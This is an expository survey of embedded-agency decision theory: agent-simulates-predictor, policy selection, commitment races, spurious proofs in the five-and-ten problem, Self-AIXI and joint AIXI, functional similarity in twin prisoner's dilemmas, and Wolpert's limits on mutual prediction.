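In a variant called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has the predictor's code and far more computing power than the predictor. The name comes from the online post *Example decision theory problem*.

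Before choosing, the agent runs the predictor's program and learns what it predicted. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent therefore takes both in either case. The predictor is too slow to simulate the agent, but it can follow this short argument, so it predicts that the agent will take both and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could not work out the prediction might have taken one box, and a predictor able to foresee that would have given it $1,000,000.

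The payoff depends only on what the agent takes and what the predictor expects it to take. An equally powerful agent that reliably took one box, whatever it had calculated, would get the million. If someone who favours taking both boxes objects that the predictor penalises intelligence, this agent is a counterexample.

Learning from experience does not produce such an agent. Suppose a BRIA faces this predictor repeatedly, and one of its hypotheses runs the predictor's program, recommends taking both boxes, and promises exactly the amount they contain. The promises are always accurate, so the agent's average reward must eventually match them. Each time the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000 less than promised. It can therefore take one box in only a vanishing share of rounds, and a predictor that is nearly always right will nearly always leave the opaque box empty. The earlier result holds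 only for predictors that none of the agent's hypotheses can run in time.

A more direct remedy is to choose a policy before using the extra computing power. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page links the problem to Abram Demski's policy selection, a proposal of this kind. The agent thinks briefly, then decides how it will act on anything it calculates later, while it still can't tell what the predictor will do. If at that stage it thinks the predictor has a 99% chance of recognising its policy, "take one box whatever I find out" is worth $990,000 on average, and "always take both" is worth $11,000. It adopts the first policy and keeps to it even after working out that the box is full.

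The agent must decide how long to think before choosing a policy, and no single stopping point suits every problem. If it waits too long, it already knows the prediction, but if it chooses too soon, it relies on beliefs that a little more thought would have corrected. For example, the predictor might ignore the agent and always leave the box empty, in which case the agent gives up $1,000 for nothing by following its policy. The agent could add an exception for predictors that turn out to ignore it, but it would have to decide early, with the same poor beliefs, which discoveries will count.

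The agent could also use proofs, taking one box if it can prove that the predictor expects this, while the predictor fills the box if it can prove that the agent will take only one. By Löb's theorem, both proof searches succeed, as they do for two copies of DupocBot. But this agent takes one box even after proving that it could take the other $1,000 too, so someone must already have chosen that policy for it. Functional decision theory, which evaluates the decision procedure instead of the single act, provides a reason to choose that policy but does not determine how long to calculate first.

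### Committing before looking

Choosing a policy early helps against Newcomb's predictor, but it can be disastrous when both sides do it. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5.

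If B throws her steering wheel out of the window and A sees it, A's best response is to swerve, so he gets 1 and she gets 5. B gains from this only because A can find out what she has done and will respond in his own interest. A's better model of B therefore leaves him with 2 points fewer than if both had swerved.

Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before learning about the other's commitments, regardless of who commits earlier in clock time. A driver who has not yet thought about the other's commitments can't give in to them, so each has an incentive to commit before thinking very much. Suppose each driver decides whether to commit without knowing what the other has done, an uncommitted driver gives way to a committed one, and two uncommitted drivers both swerve. If A thinks B commits with probability r, committing gives him 5(1 − r), and waiting gives him r + 3(1 − r). Committing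 is better whenever r is below ⅔. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability ⅔, they crash four times in nine, and each averages 1⅔ instead of the 3 he would get if both swerved.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the crash and choose better commitments. *The Commitment Races problem* replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to choose wisely. Two agents might each resolve to punish bullying, with slightly different ideas of a fair division, and discover the difference only when they meet. Another objection is that people seldom ruin each other this way. Kokotajlo answers that human commitments are hard to make binding, whereas an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, and that reputation may restrain such systems less. He is not certain that the problem is big, and the argument assumes agents that consider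 only consequences and never how a threat came about.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that each side refuse to simulate the other until it has made its own commitment, because a threat cannot influence someone who has not yet seen it. Within days the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to a narrower claim, that the method could stop a small overlap between commitments from growing into a disaster. For example, if A and B each commit to taking 55% of a pie before simulating the other, they still have to deal with the 10% that both have claimed.

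## Agents that predict themselves along with others

When agents A and B model each other, an accurate model of B includes B's model of A. If both models are accurate, A can work out what B expects it to do and so learn its own next move before making it. The agents in earlier sections mostly avoid this situation. AIXI predicts what it will observe but never what it will do, and an agent that consults a reflective oracle in a one-round game holds everyone else's move fixed while comparing its own options. An embedded agent's decision is part of the world it is trying to predict, so the agent has to be able to choose while also predicting itself.

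### Dividing by zero

The obvious way to compare actions in such a world is by conditional probability. The probability of an outcome X given an action a is

P(X | a) = P(X and a) / P(a).

Say Emmy is about to play the prisoner's dilemma. She thinks there is a 20% chance that she will cooperate and a 15% chance that she and her opponent both will. So if she cooperates, her opponent will too with probability 0.15/0.20, or 75%. But if she is certain that she will defect, both numbers are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. She can't work out the expected payoff of cooperating, so she can't check that defecting is better.

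Demski and Garrabrant point out that a standard Bayesian agent can hardly avoid this problem. It is logically omniscient, so if it knows its own program, it also knows its own move. An agent that is not logically omniscient does not automatically face the problem, but it may still learn enough about itself to face it.

### The five-and-ten problem

Agents that reason with proofs have a similar difficulty, even though their reasoning involves no division. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as a program that searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The world is a second program, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes.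 The agent knows both programs.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though the program looks safe. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. If P has a proof, the agent's search succeeds and it takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is a conditional with a false first part, which counts as true.
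3. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this from the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent proves is correct. Its mistake is to treat "if I take the $10, I get $0" as information about what taking the $10 would yield, when the sentence is true only because the agent does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of this sentence spurious. More thinking does not help, since an agent that stopped searching for proofs early would have taken the $10.

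The program may seem rigged, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what the two actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the action with the better outcome. It succeeds in this simple world, because there is a very short proof that each bill is worth its face value. But if the world computes the same payoffs in a roundabout way, a proof of the actual payoffs has to follow the whole computation. A spurious proof can bypass that computation and stay short, so the agent may find it first.

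People don't have this trouble. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5. That belief is odd but harmless, because she still ranks the $5 below the $10. The agent in the example has its odd belief about the better option, so it never takes that option and never finds out what it would have received.

### A small chance of doing otherwise

No agent can be completely certain of its own actions, because hardware can fail. This uncertainty keeps the agent from dividing by zero when it conditions on an action, but it doesn't make the resulting probabilities sensible. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's cases, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right is then strong evidence of damage, and damaged agents do badly for many reasons. An agent that keeps going left because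 of this evidence has learned nothing about the paths. Uncertainty doesn't protect proof-based agents either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can construct the same spurious proof about the case in which it does.

A more promising remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random. An agent that has taken the $10 a few times by chance has seen what it gets. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could dismiss those occasions as a special case. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of its next one.

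An agent that explores at random learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's code, and turns away anyone who would steal. The interviewer may not predict a theft that depends on a rare coin toss, and may not think it worth punishing, so an exploring agent learns that stealing pays, even though an agent that steals as a policy would never get the job.

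### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that is uncertain of its own policy. Instead of planning far ahead as AIXI does, it keeps two weighted averages of hypotheses, ξ for the environment and ζ for its own policy. After a history h, it takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = the total reward to expect in ξ from taking a now and then behaving as ζ predicts.

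Each choice is therefore at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as the action its self-model predicts. The self-model then learns to predict these choices, and the next improvement starts from the updated self-model. If all goes well, looking one step ahead eventually works as well as planning indefinitely far ahead.

Predicting its own actions can lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose an agent plays a two-stage game and cares only about its points in that game. At the first stage, it can take 0.6 points and stop, or pass. If it passes, it can press a button for 1 point or do nothing for 0 points. AIXI calculates that it would press the button, so it passes. Self-AIXI may start with a self-model that gives only a 50% chance of pressing. It then values passing at 0.5 points, so it takes the 0.6. However often it plays, it never reaches the button and never discovers that it would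 have pressed it.

Kim and Lee (2026) say in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that the original argument for Self-AIXI becoming optimal rests on unjustified assumptions, which they replace with random exploration. If the agent in the example acts at random 10% of the time, it passes by chance in one game out of 20. At the second stage it presses the button 95% of the time, including random presses. Once its self-model reflects this, the estimated value of passing rises above 0.6, and the agent passes deliberately from then on. Kim and Lee prove that an exploring Self-AIXI ends up close to optimal, with a shortfall that depends on how often it explores.

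This requires the agent's own policy to be among the hypotheses in ζ, which is the grain of truth condition applied to the agent's beliefs about itself. Catt and colleagues assumed this without constructing a suitable class of hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using reflective oracles, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, independently did the same.

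Kim and Lee also describe an agent that has no model of the environment. It predicts only the total reward that will follow each action. That total depends on the agent's own later choices, so it needs a grain of truth about itself even when it is alone. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each round counts 90% as much as the one before, the agent can come within 0.1 of the best possible value while exploring once in a thousand rounds. When several such agents play together, each eventually comes close to a best response to the others, so they approach a Nash equilibrium.

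Self-AIXI doesn't divide by zero, because each hypothesis about the environment specifies what would follow from every action, including those the agent never takes. But the agent updates the two averages separately, using its actions to learn only about its policy and its observations to learn only about the environment. If Self-AIXI plays the prisoner's dilemma against its twin and discovers that it is about to cooperate, it learns nothing about what the twin will do.

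### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way of putting the agent into its own picture of the world. Their joint AIXI applies one universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. The prediction for the next percept e after history h and action a is

ξ(e | h, a) = ξ(h, a, e) / ξ(h, a).

The universal prior gives every finite sequence some probability, so the denominator is never zero. Actions now count as evidence, so a hypothesis gains weight when it predicted what the agent did. This changes what the agent expects to see next.

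Every hypothesis now has to predict the agent's actions as well, but those actions come from a calculation that none of the hypotheses can carry out. Since it is hard to guarantee anything about such actions, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst and let an adversary choose them. They then test the predictor in a very simple environment, where the agent plays 0 or 1 and the reward equals its action. AIXI learns this pattern because its hypotheses take the actions as given, and the hypothesis that the reward equals the action is never wrong. But for some sequence of actions that no program could generate, the probability joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the correct reward keeps falling short of 1 by more than some fixed amount.

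Some programs in the universal prior stop producing output, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each by their sum. For example, a predictor might give 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.001 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.399 to the sequence ending there. After normalisation, the correct reward has probability 0.6/0.601, or about 99.8%. Using an earlier theorem about universal prediction, Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in every computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts keep coming. The unnormalised predictor's lasting error in the copying environment is therefore the probability it keeps giving to the sequence ending, rather than to the wrong reward.

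It is an open question whether normalisation also helps when the environment is random. It is also unclear how much the failure matters in practice, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the sequence on which its predictor fails. With a reflective oracle, an agent's hypotheses cover its own actions, and there is no reason to treat those actions as if an adversary chose them.

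### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues build their embedded Bayesian agents on the same joint prediction, but assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about itself. Each hypothesis is a *universe* λ, which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs twice in every round, once on what it does and once on what it then observes. For an action a after history h, the first update is

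w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where w is the weight of a universe and ρ is the weighted average of all of them. An *embedded best response* is a policy that maximises expected reward when the agent predicts the consequences of each action after making this update. To rule out division by zero, Meulemans and colleagues require what they call a grain of uncertainty, which means that ρ gives every possible history and action some probability. Including one completely random universe among the hypotheses is enough.

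Here is a case with four universes, each containing A and one opponent, B, who play a single prisoner's dilemma.

| Universe | Prior | If A cooperates | If A defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Only A cooperates | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Only B cooperates | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Both defect | 40% | 0% | 80% |

Before taking his own move into account, A thinks B has a 50% chance of cooperating. Cooperating raises his probability that she cooperates to 80%, and defecting lowers it to 20%. His move is only evidence about which universe he is in, and does not affect her move in any of them.

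Meulemans and colleagues call such a dependence between an agent's policy and the rest of its universe *functional similarity*. It can arise because two agents have a common origin, such as shared genes or the same underlying AI model, or because they arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. Let π be A's policy and ν the rest of the universe, including B. The degree of functional similarity in one universe is

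S = log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ],

and the average of S over all universes is the mutual information between π and ν, a standard measure of how much learning one thing tells about another. In the example, each separate policy has probability one half. S is therefore log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.68 bits, when the players make the same move, and −1.32 bits when they make different moves. The average is 0.28 bits. If it were zero, the agent would behave exactly like a dualistic one.

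Similarity also helps with prediction. In the universe where both cooperate, A's total prediction loss is at most log₂(1/0.4), or 1.32 bits. If he kept the same beliefs about himself and about B but treated them as unrelated, the bound would be 2 bits. The difference is again 0.68. These figures are only upper limits on the loss, but Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, averaged over the agent's own prior, the joint predictor never does worse than the separated one.

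The name implies slightly more than the formula measures, as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Mutual information measures any dependence, including a tendency to make opposite moves. If the 40% universes were those where A and B make different moves, the average would still be 0.28 bits, but A's cooperation would be evidence that B defects.

### Should twins cooperate?

Suppose the other player matches A's move with probability q, whichever move he makes. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating brings 3 if she matches and 0 if she doesn't, for an average of 3q. Defecting brings 1 if she matches and 5 if she doesn't, for an average of q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperation pays when

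3q > 5 − 4q, that is, when q > 5/7.

In the four-universe example q is 0.8, so cooperating has an expected value of 2.4 and defecting 1.8. For an exact copy, q is 1 and the values are 3 and 1. Cooperating is better when q is above about 71%, a threshold that corresponds to only 0.14 bits of shared information if each move is equally likely beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant asked how an agent's control over its near-copies should decrease as they become less alike. For this game, q gives an answer, at least for agents who accept the method.

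The method is evidential decision theory, which causal decision theorists reject. A barometer's needle is good evidence of the weather, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Similarly, B makes her move in another room, and nothing A does can affect it. A causal reasoner therefore updates on what he observes but not on his own choice, so in the example his probability that B cooperates stays at 50%. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 and defecting 3, and defecting would be worth more at any other probability too.

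Evidential reasoners reply that A is uncertain which universe he lives in and treats his choice as evidence on that question, without claiming that it influences B. They argue that ignoring this evidence would make his expectations worse. When B is an exact copy, the causal reasoner also counts on the chance of getting 5 points, which two identical players can never get. Two evidential copies get 3 points each, while two causal copies get 1 each.

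A causal decision theorist can accept the scores and still argue that each cooperating copy should have defected. Each would have got 5 by defecting if the other's move had stayed the same, so on this view the copies did well because each happened to face a cooperator. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem. No experiment could resolve it, because both sides agree on what each kind of agent will earn. They disagree about whether to compare policies or to compare actions while holding the rest of the world fixed.

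For exact copies, the evidential side has the better case, because the rules exclude a situation in which one copy changes its move and the other doesn't. For agents who are merely alike, much depends on where q comes from. Machines from the same factory might make the same move 80% of the time on average, but if A is one of the few who stop to think about the correlation, he reasons differently from the others, and the average is weak evidence about his own case. He needs the rate of matching among agents who reason as he does, and he may have no way to estimate it.

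Wyeth and Hutter mention a mixture that might let an agent avoid deciding at the start whether to treat actions as evidence. The mixture includes some hypotheses that treat them as evidence and some that don't. Each hypothesis gains or loses weight only by how well it predicts percepts, so experience favours whichever kind predicts them better.

### What repeated play converges to

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for agents who reason evidentially. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's policy is an embedded best response to his own beliefs about universes, and nothing that happens in the game contradicts those beliefs. The players may still disagree about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the players know one another's policies and agree on a probability distribution over the universes that the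 relations between them allow. For instance, these may be only universes in which both players run the same program. When a player considers an action he never takes, this shared distribution determines how the others would have acted. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but the reverse is not always true.

Their convergence theorem is the counterpart of Kalai and Lehrer's. It applies to the same kind of repeated game. Each player's beliefs must contain a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth, which here covers his own policy along with everyone else's. If each plays an embedded best response, then

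for every ε > 0 there is a time T such that, at any time t ≥ T, play from t onwards is an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε.

The ε in the name means that the players' beliefs about the course of play may be off by up to ε. Convergence to the stricter embedded equilibrium requires further conditions.

The theorem does not tell players which equilibrium to expect, and the prior can decide between cooperation and defection. Meulemans and colleagues show this with two identical agents who don't know that they are identical. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator nothing. Defecting therefore gains exactly 1 point against any fixed move, and cooperating gains exactly 1 against a copy, so an agent cooperates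 once it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy. Each agent begins with a probability α that the other has the same policy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a common prior. Let m(k) be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior would defect k times in a row against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other is a copy are

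α to (1 − α) · m(k),

because two independent agents would both have had to defect k times, whereas with copies one policy accounts for everything.

In one example, the prior probability α that the other agent is a copy is 1%. Policies that defect forever against a defector get 0.5% of the prior, and the remaining policies defect half the time. Both agents defect at first because they think a copy is very unlikely. The probability they assign to a copy rises to 44% after seven rounds and 53% after eight. They cooperate from the ninth round on, and grow more confident each time their actions match. But if the policies that defect forever against a defector make up 2% of the prior, the probability of a copy never exceeds 34%, and the agents defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria.

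### Do simple universes contain similar agents?

Much therefore depends on α, which Meulemans and colleagues argue should be large because universes with similar agents are simpler. A program for a universe with two unrelated agents has to describe both, but if the agents are copies, it can describe one and add an instruction to run it twice. If each agent takes 100 bits to describe and the instruction takes 10, the description is 110 bits long instead of 200. A simplicity prior like AIXI's then makes the universe with copies 2⁹⁰ times as probable as the one with that particular pair of unrelated agents. More generally, they show that under a prior of this kind, the mutual information between the agent and the rest of its universe is always above zero.

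This makes similarity a consequence of preferring simple explanations, which is more satisfying than adding it by hand, but it doesn't make α large. A copy is far more probable than any one equally complex stranger, but there are so many possible strangers that their combined weight is large. Once A's own program is given, specifying a copy of it takes 10 more bits, so the copy's share of the remaining probability is only about one in a thousand. A simplicity prior also gives high probability to very short programs such as "always defect", and those are the strangers that kept the two agents above from ever cooperating. So q may be far below 5/7 even when mutual information is above zero.

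The convergence theorem applies only if the same prior also contains a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition with either a reflective oracle or their own alternative, so their agents are as uncomputable as the ones they build on.

### Actions that nobody takes

Once two agents cooperate reliably, each becomes almost certain of its own next move, and the problem of dividing by zero returns in a milder form. Suppose A gives probability 1 − ε to the universe in which both cooperate and ε to the one in which both defect. However small ε is, defecting would convince A that B defects too, so A cooperates. If A instead gives the ε to the universe in which A defects and B cooperates, defecting would convince A that B cooperates, so A does better to defect. As ε shrinks to zero, the two sets of beliefs converge on the same prediction but still lead A to opposite actions. Meulemans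 and colleagues define the exact form of their equilibrium by taking a limit of this kind, so whether mutual cooperation counts as an equilibrium depends on the choice of limit.

Play cannot correct the wrong choice, because an agent that never defects never sees how its twin responds to defection. Such errors matter little in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because some Nash equilibrium still produces the same play. Evidential agents have no such guarantee, since their false beliefs can support behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium. Only an agreed account of how the agents are related would show whether that behaviour is justified.

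Random exploration, which solved the problem for Self-AIXI, makes matters worse here. Suppose two cooperating copies, A and B, each defect in 1% of rounds, using separate coin tosses. When A defects, B still cooperates 99% of the time, so A averages 4.96 points from defecting and 2.97 from cooperating. If A takes this as evidence of what defection brings, it switches to defecting. B has had the same experience and switches too, and both drop to about 1 point per round. Their records accurately showed what happens when one copy defects by accident, but when one copy deliberately changes its policy, the other does too. Tossing a single coin for both would have given them the right answer, but they would have no reason to do so unless they already knew they were copies.

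## Physical limits on mutual prediction

Whether two copies of an agent share a coin toss depends on how their machines are connected, which their code doesn't specify. The code also doesn't specify where each agent stores its model of the other, how long that model takes to run, or whether the other agent can see it. Each of these limits prediction independently.

### Size, time and disturbance

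Suppose B repeatedly plays 2,000 heads followed by one tail, which she can do with eleven bits of memory. A tries to predict her with ten bits, so he has 1,024 possible internal states, and his next state depends only on his present one and what he has just seen. While B plays heads, A sees the same thing every round, so within 1,024 rounds he returns to an earlier state and cycles through the same states for the rest of the run. If he correctly predicts the tail, he must have already predicted tails wrongly when he was in the same state earlier in the run. A therefore makes at least one mistake in every cycle, whatever program he runs.

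The same limit applies to any agent with a finite memory. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove that the capacity of an agent simulated inside its environment cannot exceed the size of its internal state, so it cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. A could keep count in a notebook, but the notebook would then be part of his model, and B might be able to read it.

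A model small enough to store may still run too slowly. Suppose A and B have equally fast machines, and simulating one step of the other's machine takes c steps, where c is greater than 1. If A spends time T_A simulating all of B's deliberation, which takes time T_B, then T_A ≥ c·T_B. If B also simulates all of A's deliberation, then T_B ≥ c·T_A. Together these give T_A ≥ c²·T_A, which is impossible. With c = 10, A needs ten hours to reproduce one hour of B's deliberation, and B needs a hundred hours to reproduce A's ten. At least one of them must stop simulating early or find a shortcut, such as a proof about what the other's program does. Lewis and Richardson objected to Scriven that the predictor and the avoider may not both have time to finish, and their objection applies to any pair of machines like these.

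Demski and Garrabrant's cartographer illustrates disturbance. Road builders read her map and then build a road that it does not show. More paper and time would not help her, because they would do the same with any map she drew. If she locks the map in a drawer until the road is finished, the builders can no longer make it wrong by reacting to it, though she may still run out of paper or time. If B can reach the machine that holds A's model, she can cause a cruder disturbance by overwriting the model or switching off the machine.

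Avoiding one constraint often makes another worse. A compressed model takes up less space but needs time to unpack. Adding a second machine saves time but gives B something else to inspect.

### Wolpert's inference devices

Even with unlimited memory and speed, two agents in the same universe cannot both be infallible about each other. Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves this from a very general definition that covers prediction, observation and memory.

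Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* consists of two functions on U. The *setup* X(u) describes how the device is configured in history u, including the question it has to answer. The *conclusion* Y(u) is its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. Let Γ(u) be some fact about the history, such as whether the sky is cloudy at noon. The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that

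in every history with X(u) = x, Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise.

A weather forecaster weakly infers whether noon will be cloudy if one setup guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?". The definition is lenient because it counts a device that is right by accident. It also allows answers after the event, so it covers observation and memory as well as prediction. This strengthens the results, because a device that fails this test also fails any stricter one.

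No device can weakly infer its own conclusion. It would need a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to "Is your answer no?", but both "yes" and "no" are wrong. Wolpert turns this into a question about the future. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe answers a question at 11 o'clock. Take all the states of the universe in which it answers yes, and let H be the set of states that these turn into by noon. Now suppose the question is "Will the universe be outside H at noon?" The universe will be in H if the computer answers yes and outside H if it answers no, so either answer is wrong, even if the computer's input contains the correct answer.

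Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, showed that no computer can reliably predict the future of every external system before it happens. This holds regardless of limits on size and time, even if the computer is infinitely fast and more powerful than any ordinary program. The proof assumes that the universe could contain another computer as powerful as the first.

Critics may object that the question about H is really a question about the computer's own answer, and that nobody needs a forecaster to handle such questions. Wolpert largely accepts this, noting that the limits are often irrelevant because people usually want a device to infer only certain facts. But the limits are relevant when two agents try to predict each other, because each wants to infer the other's conclusion.

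Call two devices *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert's theorem about pairs is:

No two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other.

Suppose that A and B are distinguishable and that each weakly infers the other's conclusion.

1. A can correctly answer "Does B say yes?", so he has an agreeing setup, in which Y_A = Y_B in every history.
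2. B can correctly answer "Does A say no?", so she has a disagreeing setup, in which Y_B = −Y_A in every history.
3. Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both of these setups.
4. In that history, Y_A = Y_B = −Y_A. This is impossible, because Y_A is either 1 or −1.

The proof is a diagonal argument split between two agents. The agents are also playing matching pennies, with yes for heads and no for tails, because A has to match B's answer and B has to give the opposite of A's.

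The theorem allows one of the two to infer the other. Wolpert's example uses a grid of coloured particles, and a table of setups works in the same way:

| | B's first setup | B's second setup |
|---|---|---|
| A's first setup | Same answer | Same answer |
| A's second setup | Opposite answers | Opposite answers |

Device A weakly infers device B because A's first setup guarantees that their answers match and its second guarantees that their answers are opposite. In a table with A's setups as rows and B's as columns, B could infer A only if one column contained only matching answers and another only opposite ones. But any column of opposite answers would cross A's row of matching ones, and the answers in that cell cannot both match and be opposite. So in any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest.

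### How much depends on the premises

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not rule out very accurate predictors. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, describes two distinguishable devices that infer each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect. In one version, both devices are in their agreeing setups 94% of the time, and each of the other three combinations of setups occurs 2% of the time. Their answers match when both are in their agreeing setups and differ otherwise. A device in its agreeing setup is then right in 94 of 96 cases, or about 98% of the time, and a device in its disagreeing setup is always right.

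These devices do so well because they rarely face opposed questions. When one is in its agreeing setup and the other is in its disagreeing setup, exactly one of them must be wrong, but this happens in only 4% of cases. Suppose instead that independent tosses of a fair coin choose the two setups. The questions are then opposed half the time, so even if both devices are right whenever the questions are compatible, their average accuracy is only 75%.

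Wolpert's bound for this case uses a scale on which guessing scores 0 and perfect inference scores 1. The product of the two devices' scores is at most ¼, which they can reach by scoring ½ each, which means being right 75% of the time. He compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although his framework includes no measure of distance or time. In matching pennies the questions are opposed in every round, so the two players' success rates always add to 100%. How accurately two agents can predict each other therefore depends heavily on how often their aims conflict.

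The proof also needs every combination of setups to be possible. Suppose a single switch puts both devices either in their agreeing setups, where their answers match, or in their disagreeing setups, where their answers differ. Each device then infers the other perfectly, because the switch cannot put one in an agreeing setup and the other in a disagreeing one.

Exact copies with identical inputs may escape the theorem in this way, since their setups never differ. Sharing a program is not enough, because if an experimenter can give the two copies different questions, their setups are distinguishable and the theorem applies. Functional similarity may make some combinations of setups less likely, but it avoids the contradiction only if it makes the opposed combination impossible. Determinism alone does not rule out that combination, because U contains the histories that follow from every starting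 state the laws allow.

Even devices that share a cause cannot fully control each other. Wolpert defines *strong inference* as the case where one device can force another into any setup and still correctly answer questions about the other's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Otherwise B could force A into A's agreeing setup while B was in a disagreeing one, and the same contradiction would follow.

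Finally, the theorem requires each device to give a yes-or-no output. Players with a reflective oracle do not violate it, because they know the probabilities of each other's moves but may still be wrong about a particular move.

### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers had found similar limits while arguing about determinism and free choice. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that even under classical physics, a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future states. Ten years later Donald MacKay argued that a person is not bound to believe a prediction based on the state of their brain, because believing it would change that state. An observer who doesn't reveal the prediction to the person may still predict them correctly. Scriven's avoider goes further than the person in MacKay's argument, because he works out the prediction in order to defeat it.

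The avoider can also be a machine. Philosophers use the term "counterpredictive device" for a machine that does the opposite of any prediction it receives. Such a machine is easy to build. One example is a lamp with a sensor that reads a computer screen at one minute to noon. At noon, the lamp stays off if the screen showed "on", and lights if the screen showed "off" or was blank. If the world is deterministic and the computer has the laws of physics and the exact state of everything nearby, it seems that the computer should be able to predict the lamp, but also that the lamp should be able to make any displayed prediction false.

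This is consistent with determinism. The state of the world at 11 o'clock determines both what the screen will show and what the lamp will do, and the screen will show either a wrong prediction or none. The computer may still be able to predict the lamp correctly. If it is going to leave the screen blank, it can work out that the lamp will light and store that prediction where the sensor cannot read it, but displaying the prediction would make it wrong.

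The paradox arises only if the lamp receives the prediction, either from the screen or by repeating the computer's calculation, and the computer finishes early enough for the lamp to respond. If the calculation ends at one o'clock, it correctly describes what happened at noon, but the lamp can no longer change that. Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven relies on this second condition. Alice's sealed envelope prevents the first from being met, unless Bob can calculate what is in it.

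A prediction can be correct even if it arrives in time for its subject to react. Wolpert argues that adaptive control theory, the study of controllers that adjust to the systems they control, refutes an earlier, informal argument that a prediction cannot allow for the effect of the person's learning it. A simple example supports him. If 90 − x/2 people visit a beach when a radio station forecasts x visitors, a forecast of 60 is correct even though everyone hears it. No such forecast exists for the lamp, because it has only two states and does the opposite of whichever is predicted. A forecast of 50% would be consistent only if the lamp lit at random on receiving it, and its builder has no reason to add that feature.

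Wolpert's theorem assumes that each device is infallible about the other, instead of setting a deadline or requiring anyone to disclose a prediction. B's answer can be guaranteed to differ from A's only if something connects the two, such as a view of his screen, a copy of his calculation or a common switch. If A keeps his answer from B and nothing else connects them, she can't infer it, but he may still be able to infer hers. The theorem allows this, just as a counterpredictive device can be predicted in private.

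### Agents computed by their environment

The theorem about pairs does not describe how an agent in such a world should think. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) was an early attempt to define intelligence for such agents. It starts with an agent that shares computer memory with its environment, then has the environment do all of the agent's computation as well. The environment can therefore change the agent, and the environment's limits on space and time also apply to the agent. In the most extreme version, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe.

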